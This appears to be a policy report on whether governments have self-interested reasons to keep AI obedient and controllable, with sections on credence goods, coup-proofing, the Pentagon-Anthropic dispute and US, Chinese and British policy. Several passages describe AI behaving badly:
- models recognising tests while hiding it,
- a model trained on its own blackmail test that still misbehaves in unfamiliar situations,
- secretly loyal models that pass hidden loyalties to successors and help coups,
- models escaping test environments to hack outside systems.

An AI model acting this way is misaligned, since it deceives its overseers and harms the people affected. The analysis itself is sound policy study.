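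The tools are still useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using one to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the model's internal activity showed it had recognised a test, although nothing it wrote revealed this. AI agents with the tool were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. A state could therefore learn more by inspecting its AI's internal activity than by testing its behaviour alone, but it still couldn't be sure of finding a fault that nobody had planted.

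Supervising an AI once it is in use is not a complete substitute either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening.

### A state that builds its own AI

A garage can profit by cheating its customers, but a state seems to have no such reason to cheat itself. If a government builds its AI in its own laboratory, no company profits from skipping the alignment work. The laboratory's staff would also suffer in a catastrophe, and the government can order them to open their records.

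The person who decides whether to rely on the AI is seldom the person who built it. A president depends on a ministry, the ministry on a laboratory, and the laboratory on contractors. Each has an incentive to make its work look good to the level above, even without a profit motive. A laboratory director who reports that the AI is ready may get a bigger budget, while one who asks for another six months may lose the project. If an engineer's doubts have to pass through four levels to reach the president, and each level passes them on 80 percent of the time, the president will hear of them only 41 percent of the time. NASA did not build shuttles for profit, yet its managers estimated the danger to be far lower than its engineers did.

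A state can be misled about its AI's alignment even if everyone reporting to it is honest. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its own test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A government laboratory with a deadline could train its model the same way and report the excellent score in good faith. Anthropic published the problem, but a secret military project would have fewer outsiders to notice it and fewer ways to make it known.

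### Remedies from other markets

Buyers who understand a credence good get better treatment. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. A government that employs its own AI researchers is more like the doctors, as long as those researchers answer to the leadership rather than to the laboratory.

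A state could also separate the people who test an AI from those who build it. The audits that exposed the weakness in Anthropic's training were informative because the training had not targeted them. A state should therefore keep some of its tests secret from its laboratory and replace them once the laboratory has learned what they contain. However, outside testers know less about the system. Dulleck and colleagues mention research on heart disease which found that treatment cost more when the same provider diagnosed and treated patients, but that patients sometimes did better. Testers can also have bad incentives. If the government paid them for every fault they found, they might report trivial ones, much as a mechanic might recommend unnecessary repairs.

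Britain already has a public tester, AISI, that sells no AI. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers, so a bad result need not stop a company from releasing a model. Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. The model involved was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its work only around the start of October. Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor security as well as alignment faults, and planned an independent review by METR.

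Liability was by far the most effective safeguard in the experiment, but the experiment enforced it with rules that made cheating impossible. Real liability only punishes a seller afterwards, and Dulleck and colleagues note that it requires someone to prove that the seller did a bad job. That may be feasible when an AI misreports ammunition, but after a takeover there might be no court to hear the case.

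Liability deters carelessness less when failures are rare, even if the courts survive. In the earlier example, careless work saved a laboratory 50. Suppose the government holds back part of the payment for ten years and keeps it if the AI disobeys in a crisis. If a crisis has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance that one will expose a careless laboratory within the ten years is only about 10 percent. To make carelessness unprofitable, the government would have to hold back more than 500, which is over five times what even a well-aligned AI is worth to it. Threatening officials with prison would be harsher, but it would also give them a strong reason to hide any fault they discovered.

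### Whether doubt lowers spending or raises it

A state will give up less for alignment if it doubts that the alignment programme will work. In the decision model, a state that could live with defeat would let its chance of winning fall from 50 to 38 percent to halve a 20 percent risk. If there is an even chance that the programme does nothing, the state would let it fall only to 43 percent. The same doubt raises the lowest chance of winning that the hostile state would accept from 44 to 47 percent. Both states would give up only a little more than half as much as they would for a programme they could trust.

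But doubt can also lead a cautious state to pay for a backup. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a failure that would cost the state 1,000. A programme certain to prevent it would be worth 200, so at a price of 40 the state would buy one. If each programme had only an even chance of working, the first would be worth 100, the second 50, because it matters only if the first fails, and the third 25. The state would then buy two, spending 80 rather than 40. At a price of 120, it would buy a programme that was certain to work but not one with an even chance. Doubt therefore raises spending on alignment when the work costs little compared with the expected loss, and lowers it when the work is expensive. In a race, methods that use spare chips are more likely to be worth duplicating than methods that take months.

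The backup is worth 50 only if the two programmes fail for different reasons. If both train and test their models on the same public cases, they could easily miss the same fault, and the backup would then add almost nothing.

Uncertainty about the danger itself has a different effect. Like the president with two experts, a state that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent should act on the average, 10 percent, though a leader who prefers to plan for the worse case will spend more. Uncertainty also gives the state a reason to pay for better tests. In the example, the state expects to lose 100, so it would not pay 120 for a reliable programme. But if a test could show the true risk, the state would buy the programme only when the risk was 20 percent, and would then save 80. There is a one in two chance of this, so the test is worth up to 40.

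Ordinary buyers who distrust every seller can keep their money. In the experiment, buyers without safeguards earned an average of 1.0 per round, but they could have had 1.6 by never trading. A racing state may think it has far more to lose by going without advanced AI, and so rely on a system it distrusts. It could protect itself by giving the AI only jobs where people can check the results quickly and reverse them, such as tracking ammunition while soldiers count the shells in a few depots every month. But the state would then get less use out of its AI than a rival that trusted its own AI with more.

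## Who inside the state an obedient AI would serve

The report has so far treated the state as a single buyer with a single set of orders, but some person or body has to give those orders. The head of government, the ruling party, the armed forces, the security service and the company that developed the AI may each expect the final word. Final authority could also rest with the law, because an AI could follow statutes and court rulings no matter who was giving it orders.

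Most of the time, it hardly matters which people inside the state an obedient AI serves. An AI that counts ammunition or translates a captured document can satisfy all of them at once.

### An order that a court forbids

Suppose an AI runs the cameras and police drones in a country's capital. The president orders it to find and detain twenty opposition legislators before a close vote, but the highest court forbids the arrests. Whether the AI carries out the order depends on whom it serves.

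| Principal | What its AI does |
|---|---|
| Head of government | Detains the legislators |
| Ruling party | Detains them if the party's leadership still backs the president |
| Armed forces | Waits for the general staff to decide |
| Security service | Finds the legislators, but tells the head of the service before it tells the president |
| Developing company | Detains them only if the company's rules allow it |
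| The law | Refuses, because the court has ruled |

AI systems that serve different principals within a state can each be aligned, because each does what its own principal intends. A laboratory that had solved every technical problem would still need to know which one to build. Even "the president" is ambiguous, since an AI loyal to the office would obey whoever won the next election, while an AI loyal to the person might help a defeated president overturn the result.

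A government could avoid the choice by training an AI to obey more than one principal, but that would postpone the conflict. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a hypothetical army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody tells them which comes first, so in some situations they carry out illegal orders.

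Premise 2 of the argument, that a disobedient AI is useless or dangerous, holds for each principal separately. The president and the court would each regard an AI that sided with the other as dangerously disobedient. Both might want to spend heavily on making AI obedient and still disagree about whom it should obey.

### How AI could help one person seize power

A coup normally needs accomplices. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this need, even in an established democracy.

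One way a leader could seize power is through AI that is openly loyal to them. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order they consider criminal. If obedient AI replaces enough of these people, too few are left to block the order by refusing. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter would not need to automate the whole army. Forethought expects leaders to push for such AI even if they have no plans to seize power, because it serves their everyday goals. A president could also correctly argue that the commander-in-chief has a right to give the army orders, and a war would leave little time for objections.

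An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the public while it works for somebody else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to create one. Once AI does most of a company's research, the chief executive could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, and that model could do the same to its successor. No employee would need to know. The army might later buy a descendant of these models and test it carefully, but still miss the loyalty if the testers' own AI was weaker or they couldn't see the training data. When Forethought published its analysis, hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical work, and the known examples of deceptive models were easy to expose.

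A plotter with exclusive access to the strongest AI models doesn't need AI in the army to seize power. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a few executives or officials might keep the strongest ones to themselves. They could set millions of copies to work designing weapons, planning a takeover or hacking military robots that other people had deployed. Opponents with equally good AI could use it to resist.

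These arguments depend on invented scenarios and on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. They explain how such a coup could happen but are weak evidence of how likely one is.

Better alignment helps a plotter in the first two cases, because an AI's loyalty is only useful if the plotter can depend on it. But poor alignment doesn't rule out a coup. Forethought notes that a plotter might trust an AI that was only pretending to be loyal, take power with its help and then lose power to it.

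An AI that obeys one person is a private good for that person, just as an aligned system is for the state that owns it, but it may leave the rest of the nation worse off. Suppose an AI that follows the law is worth 100 to the country, including 5 to the president, while an AI that obeys only the president is worth 40 to the president and −60 to everyone else. The president gains 35 by choosing the loyal AI, and the country loses 120. A leader who would gamble on a losing war to stay in office might value such an AI at much more than 40.

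An AI's loyalty to a leader isn't always harmful. Elected leaders have legitimate authority, and an army could lose a war if its AI sought legal advice before every shot. Forethought accepts that it is hard to write rules that reliably prevent coups without making the AI much less useful.

### Rulers who paid for loyalty

Rulers have long faced a similar choice with soldiers. Coup-proofing refers to the measures a regime takes to prevent its own army from overthrowing it. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded. Attempts then became much rarer in Iraq and Syria. Hafez al-Asad, who seized Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in power when Quinlivan wrote.

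These rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and to members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second army to balance the regular one, and paid several security agencies to watch the army and each other. Iraq's rulers had learned the danger of relying on a single agency in 1973, when the head of that agency nearly carried out a coup.

Measures to prevent coups can weaken an army as well as cost money. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, the Soviet Union sent several hundred modern T-62 tanks to both Egypt and Syria. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave its to the Republican Guard and two other divisions, which it held back, so the divisions that made the first assault had surprise and a careful plan but not the best equipment. The Guard seems to have lost many of its T-62s on the third day, in an attack by just two battalions.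 Fear of a coup may not fully explain Syria's decision, since armies also keep good units in reserve for ordinary military reasons, and Syria hoped to use these units to exploit a breakthrough. The problem is clearer in Iraq, whose chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), compared North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq. Authoritarian regimes that fear coups tend to promote, train and command their soldiers in ways that waste military power, and to restrict what officers can tell one another. Regimes that feel safe at home and have ambitions abroad tend to organise their armies much better.

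Even a ruler obsessed with coups can change how he runs his army. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, found that Iraq's army fought quite effectively in the later years of its war with Iran, after Saddam reassessed the threats he faced and changed how he promoted, trained and commanded his officers. By 1991 the army was ineffective again. A race might therefore push a leader towards reliable AI, but only while they fear the rival more than they fear enemies at home.

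Rulers could not even be sure of the loyalty they paid for. Powell (2017) cites several studies in which coup-proofing made coups less likely. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that it keeps rulers in office longer while the general risk of a coup stays high. Loyalty is a credence good, much like an AI's obedience in a crisis, because a guard who has never had a chance to rebel looks the same as a loyal one. Rulers dealt with this by paying for several guards.

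This history supports part of the private-good argument, since rulers with dangerous foreign enemies spent heavily on obedience. But they wanted loyalty to themselves, and securing it often made their armies worse at fighting. A leader who spends heavily on alignment could similarly end up with an AI that would never join a plot against the leader but would still ignore a ceasefire when the command network failed.

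AI could also make loyal forces much easier to build. Asad relied heavily on the Alawites, a religious minority that made up about 12 percent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered fewer than 14 per 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order during an internal conflict can take 20 per 1,000. A leader with one loyal AI could run as many copies as the available chips could support, and would no longer have to choose between loyal people and capable ones. Military effectiveness would still suffer somewhat if the leader reserved the best systems for the palace guard, or kept military systems from communicating so that no general could use them together.

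### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fell out over whose rules should govern the government's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead.

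Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that no supplier would have a veto over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security and bar the company from military work, or use the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security and force the company to provide it without the restrictions.

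Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The two restrictions existed only in writing. Anthropic could not enforce them through the model, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. But training can make a model apply a company's rules when a government uses it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their requests until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

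Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. This resembles Forethought's fear of secret loyalty, with Anthropic as the party the AI secretly serves. Lin found nothing in the record to support Michael's warning. Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the Pentagon tested every new version before use. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it.

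The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second, broader law, and an appeals court upheld that exclusion. Reuters reported the decision on September 25 in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The company's good intentions made no difference to the ruling. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage and deception, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably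 agree.

There is a good argument for the Pentagon's demand. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeal, argued that a company should not embed itself in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. Officials, unlike companies, answer to the public for how they fight. Permission for all lawful uses also doesn't oblige the Pentagon to put an unreliable model in charge of weapons. But somebody has to decide what is lawful while an operation is under way. In the example of the twenty legislators, the president's lawyers might approve the arrests, and the court might forbid them only after the drones had left.

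The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and this is the most revealing detail for the private-good argument. If so, replacing Claude rid the Pentagon of a supplier that might object but left it just as exposed to hidden faults. The Pentagon also gave up a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised, much as coup-proofing rulers gave up fighting power. It probably sacrificed less than they did, because other companies were ready to take Anthropic's place. If the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential, as the appeals court thought, the case is evidence of what a state will give up for control. It is weaker evidence if Lin is right that the government wanted to punish a critic.

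### Whether rival principals spend more or less

Several principals who share an AI may each be unwilling to pay to make it reliable, even if they would all benefit. Suppose making it reliable costs 60 and is worth 25 each to the president, the ruling party, the army and the security service. The work is worth 100 to them together, but none of them will pay 60 alone for a benefit of 25.

However, they may spend freely on control. Suppose each of them values sole control of the AI at 80, and each one's chance of gaining it equals its share of the four's total spending on control. Each will end up spending 15, because at that point one more unit would raise its chance by about 1.25 percentage points, which is worth just the one unit it costs. Together they will have spent 60, the full price of the reliability work, without making the AI any more reliable. Each can expect a net gain of 5, compared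 with 10 if they had split the cost of the reliability work.

Rivalry can still lead to funding for some useful work. A secretly loyal AI and a secretly misaligned one both behave well until the time comes to stop, so an army that pays for ways to expose hidden loyalties may also find faults that nobody planted. But someone has to create a secret loyalty, and doing so may leave traces in the training data, the code or an employee's memory. Investigators who rely on those traces could mistakenly clear a model that became misaligned by accident.

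Putting one person in charge would end the free-riding. If the president's share of the 100 rose from 25 to 70, the president would pay the whole 60. The private motive for reliable AI may therefore be strongest in a dictatorship, where the AI's obedience could do the most harm to everyone else. But dictators who restrict information to prevent plots may be the last to learn that their AI has a fault, so they could spend more on reliability and still achieve less.

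Forethought recommends that governments make their AI follow the law, buy military AI from several suppliers, and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that the legislature have its own technical experts, who could check what the executive is buying. Some of this would be expensive in a race, because several systems need more chips and staff than one.

Forethought points out that even powerful leaders could gain from such rules, as long as they don't know who will control the AI later. A president who expects to hand over to an opponent in two years has a selfish reason to want an AI that obeys the courts, because the opponent will inherit it, but a president who never intends to leave office lacks that reason.

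## What governments have said and spent on keeping AI controllable

If governments have a selfish reason to want obedient AI, whichever official it serves, they should already be talking about control, funding work on it and perhaps accepting delays to achieve it.

A government's statements are weak evidence that it cares about alignment, because a government that cares little can make them just as easily. Spending is better evidence, because the money could have gone to something else. Slowing down while a rival presses on is the best evidence, because speed is what a racing state needs most.

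Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all racing states would make real sacrifices for alignment and half would not.

| What a state does | Committed states that do it | Other states that do it | Chance that a state doing it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares that AI must stay under human control | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Pays for alignment research | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Slows down while its rival presses on | 30% | 2% | 94% |

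The declaration barely changes the estimate from 50 percent. A state that keeps racing still has a 42 percent chance of being committed, because most committed states also keep racing. This fits the models of races, in which a state may fund alignment out of self-interest and still deploy as fast as it can.

Public records may also understate how much states do to keep AI controllable. A government that sees its alignment methods as an advantage over its rival has reason to keep both the methods and its spending on them secret.

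### The United States

In July 2025, the Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, which the policy database AGORA lists as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In a section on interpretability, control and robustness, the administration acknowledges that even developers have a poor understanding of how the most advanced models work internally. It argues that this makes the models hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

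This comes close to an official statement of the private-good argument. The administration wanted models it could understand because it wanted to use them, and that section does not cite human extinction or harm abroad as reasons. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on all three subjects, and that the government prioritise them in its next national research plan. It also proposes events at which university researchers would test AI systems for weaknesses. The section sets no budget for any of this.

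The administration's next steps mostly concerned testing. On May 5, 2026, according to the accounting firm EY, it announced that several leading developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models before release. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump signed an executive order in June that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release, if their developers agree.

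An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign that version in late May but postponed it after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI. Trump said he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed also encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure the same early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

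The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that the administration would accept little delay for the sake of caution. Even 90 days might not have slowed the race, because a company can keep using a model for its own research while officials test it, losing sales but not much progress. The administration still rejected the longer delay, which companies could have refused anyway. However, the review was mainly about cybersecurity, and a government that thought a long wait unnecessary for that might still accept one to make sure that its own military AI obeyed.

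Outsiders can't easily judge what the tests cover. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’* that the White House went through its vetting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but had no plans to publish it. Secrecy can make a test more informative if it stops a laboratory from training its model to pass. Sharing the framework with the companies but not the public is roughly the opposite of what that would require, although officials may still be withholding individual tests from the companies.

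### The White House accord

By September, models from several American companies had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Trump responded on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

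Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
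4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord explicitly mentions alignment, and its third layer separates the people who check an AI from those who build it. The fourth layer could help when bad news doesn't reach the top. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have caught this failure to act if the warnings had reached it.

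The accord contains no penalties, no limit on speed and no new legal requirements, though it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Amodei, who had called for a slowdown that month, described it as only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

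Scott Alexander estimates that outside audits and similar demands would shorten the American lead by only two or three days. The accord does not specify an amount of alignment research. In Gan's model, even a fivefold increase in the share of computing power used for safety removes less than a third of the risk if the race continues.

The US government once gave up a capable AI system for the sake of control, when the Pentagon dropped Claude. The dispute was about whose rules the model's users would follow, not whether the model might disobey everyone.

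### China

Chinese leaders have called for controllable AI for years. Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. But at the same meeting he also called for "independent and controllable" chips and software, by which Chinese officials mean technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. A Chinese budget for controllable AI might therefore pay for domestic chips and do nothing for alignment.

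The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, is much clearer. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the standards body behind it as China's most influential on AI, and notes the framework's growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the internet regulator's website that the core aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. China Daily reports that Wang also listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework should protect. The framework makes detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

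The framework is only guidance, which companies can ignore. China's binding rules have mostly dealt with AI's influence on the public rather than with keeping AI controllable. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep its output consistent with "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. These rules do not cover models that a company hasn't offered to the public, yet companies usually use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms.

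So far, the Chinese Communist Party has used the law mainly to control what chatbots tell people. It plainly thinks this kind of obedience is worth some burden on Chinese companies. Lapses show up in everyday use, and a chatbot that criticises the party embarrasses its maker at once. A rule against rare disobedience in a crisis would be harder to write and enforce.

Chinese companies have recently started to do more. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column, argues that safety is becoming harder for the country's AI industry to treat as a sideshow. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6 percent, or about 31 models. Since then:

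- Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of the most serious risks.
- DeepSeek has paid outsiders for an assessment of whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system.
- Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu has conducted security reviews and then released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba has added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

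Moonshot gave up some capability and Zhipu gave up some time, which is better evidence than a published report. Neither sacrifice was necessarily for alignment, since reducing a model's hacking skills mainly protects against misuse. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because it can charge for access. The DeepSeek assessment is the most relevant to alignment, but an assessment requires little sacrifice.

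The state may soon go further. Officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a third version of the governance framework appeared in September 2026. Thorbecke says it explicitly adds loss of control, although preventing loss of control was already a principle of the second version. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University has also tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of loss of control are already present and measurable.

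### Britain

Britain does not build AI as capable as the best American and Chinese models, so it would lose little by slowing down. It has been more open than the United States or China about paying for alignment. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Canada's AI safety institute. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to more than £27 million and chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

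The private-good argument does not explain this spending very well, because AISI wants researchers to share what they find, which gives Britain no exclusive use of it. The calculation for the careful and careless states, in the discussion of weakest-link goods, explains it better. If Britain is in danger mainly from AI that other countries build, it can protect itself best by giving those countries better methods, so it has a selfish reason to pay for a public good.

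On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which will take some of his time. A parliamentary committee had requested a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, so even a government outside the race has delayed binding rules for its own companies.

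### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance of AI in favour of national "AI sovereignty" at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July, the UN Secretary-General called for a global system of AI governance at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was a briefing for a dialogue later that month.

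Direct talks between the two presidents produced more. They had agreed in May to restart official discussions of AI, and Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments still agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the AI agreement seventh of the eight.

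CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to disclose.

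A channel like this suits failures that mostly harm countries other than the one that built the AI. If an American model escaped and began breaking into the computers of Chinese hospitals, a quick warning would help China limit the damage and would show that nobody in Washington had ordered an attack. The United States would also benefit from showing this, so it has a selfish reason to call. But by calling, it would reveal to a rival that an American laboratory had lost control of a model, and perhaps how capable that model was.

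*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, reports that on November 10 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". If they do, each state will help make its rival's AI safer, but may also make it more capable. The same article recalls that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which implies that alignment must not slow development.

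The two met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said that both countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

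The next day, Bessent gave two versions of a military agreement between Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said more narrowly that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no military agreement. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would extend that principle to other weapons.

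Neither version would do much for alignment. The planning AI that ignored a ceasefire would have satisfied the narrower version, because officers had approved its plan before the operation began. The agreement also has no published way to verify compliance, and Thorbecke calls it the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two powers.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The restrictions cost the United States chip sales but were meant to protect its lead in AI, which Bessent called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A longer lead could give more time for alignment work, but the administration has not announced any plan to use it that way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

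### Spending on control and on capability

Few governments publish a spending figure for alignment. The table lists the closest available figures alongside some of the money the same governments have committed to making AI more capable or more widely used.

| Country | Control or safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $10 million, which Congress set aside in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI | $13.4 billion, which the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026 |
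| Britain | More than £27 million in the Alignment Project, some of it from companies and charities | Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI |
| China | No published total | About 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, in a national AI investment fund |

The American ratio is more than 1,300 to 1 and the British ratio is about 18 to 1. Including private investment would make both far more lopsided, since four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

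The comparison leaves a lot out, and some of the omissions would narrow the gap. Adding one year of AISI's own budget, about £66 million, lowers the British ratio to about 5 to 1, and the ratio falls further if the government spreads the £500 million over several years. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund research on reliable AI from other budgets, and the intelligence agencies may do so in secret. Part of the $13.4 billion will fund tests of whether drones and their software work as intended, and many of those systems are far simpler than the AI in this race. AI companies also fund alignment, so a government that buys their models indirectly pays for some of it.

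The ratio of alignment spending to chip spending can't show whether a government spends enough on alignment. Chips are expensive and alignment researchers are scarce, so the right ratio could be small. But on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the $10 million Congress set aside pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 1 in 65 million. Their proposal for AI safety and governance averages up to $1 billion a year, a hundred times that sum. Unless American officials know of much larger secret programmes, or believe that more money wouldn't make AI safer, they are spending too little, judged only by their own country's interests.

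### A national interest or cheap talk

On a hopeful reading, states already treat control of AI as a national interest and are only beginning to act on it. The American strategy gives a military reason for wanting predictable models, the accord mentions alignment by name, and Chinese standards now cover loss of control. The presidents of two rival powers endorse human control, though they disagree about regulation. Budgets and laws usually come after statements like these, most of which are less than eighteen months old.

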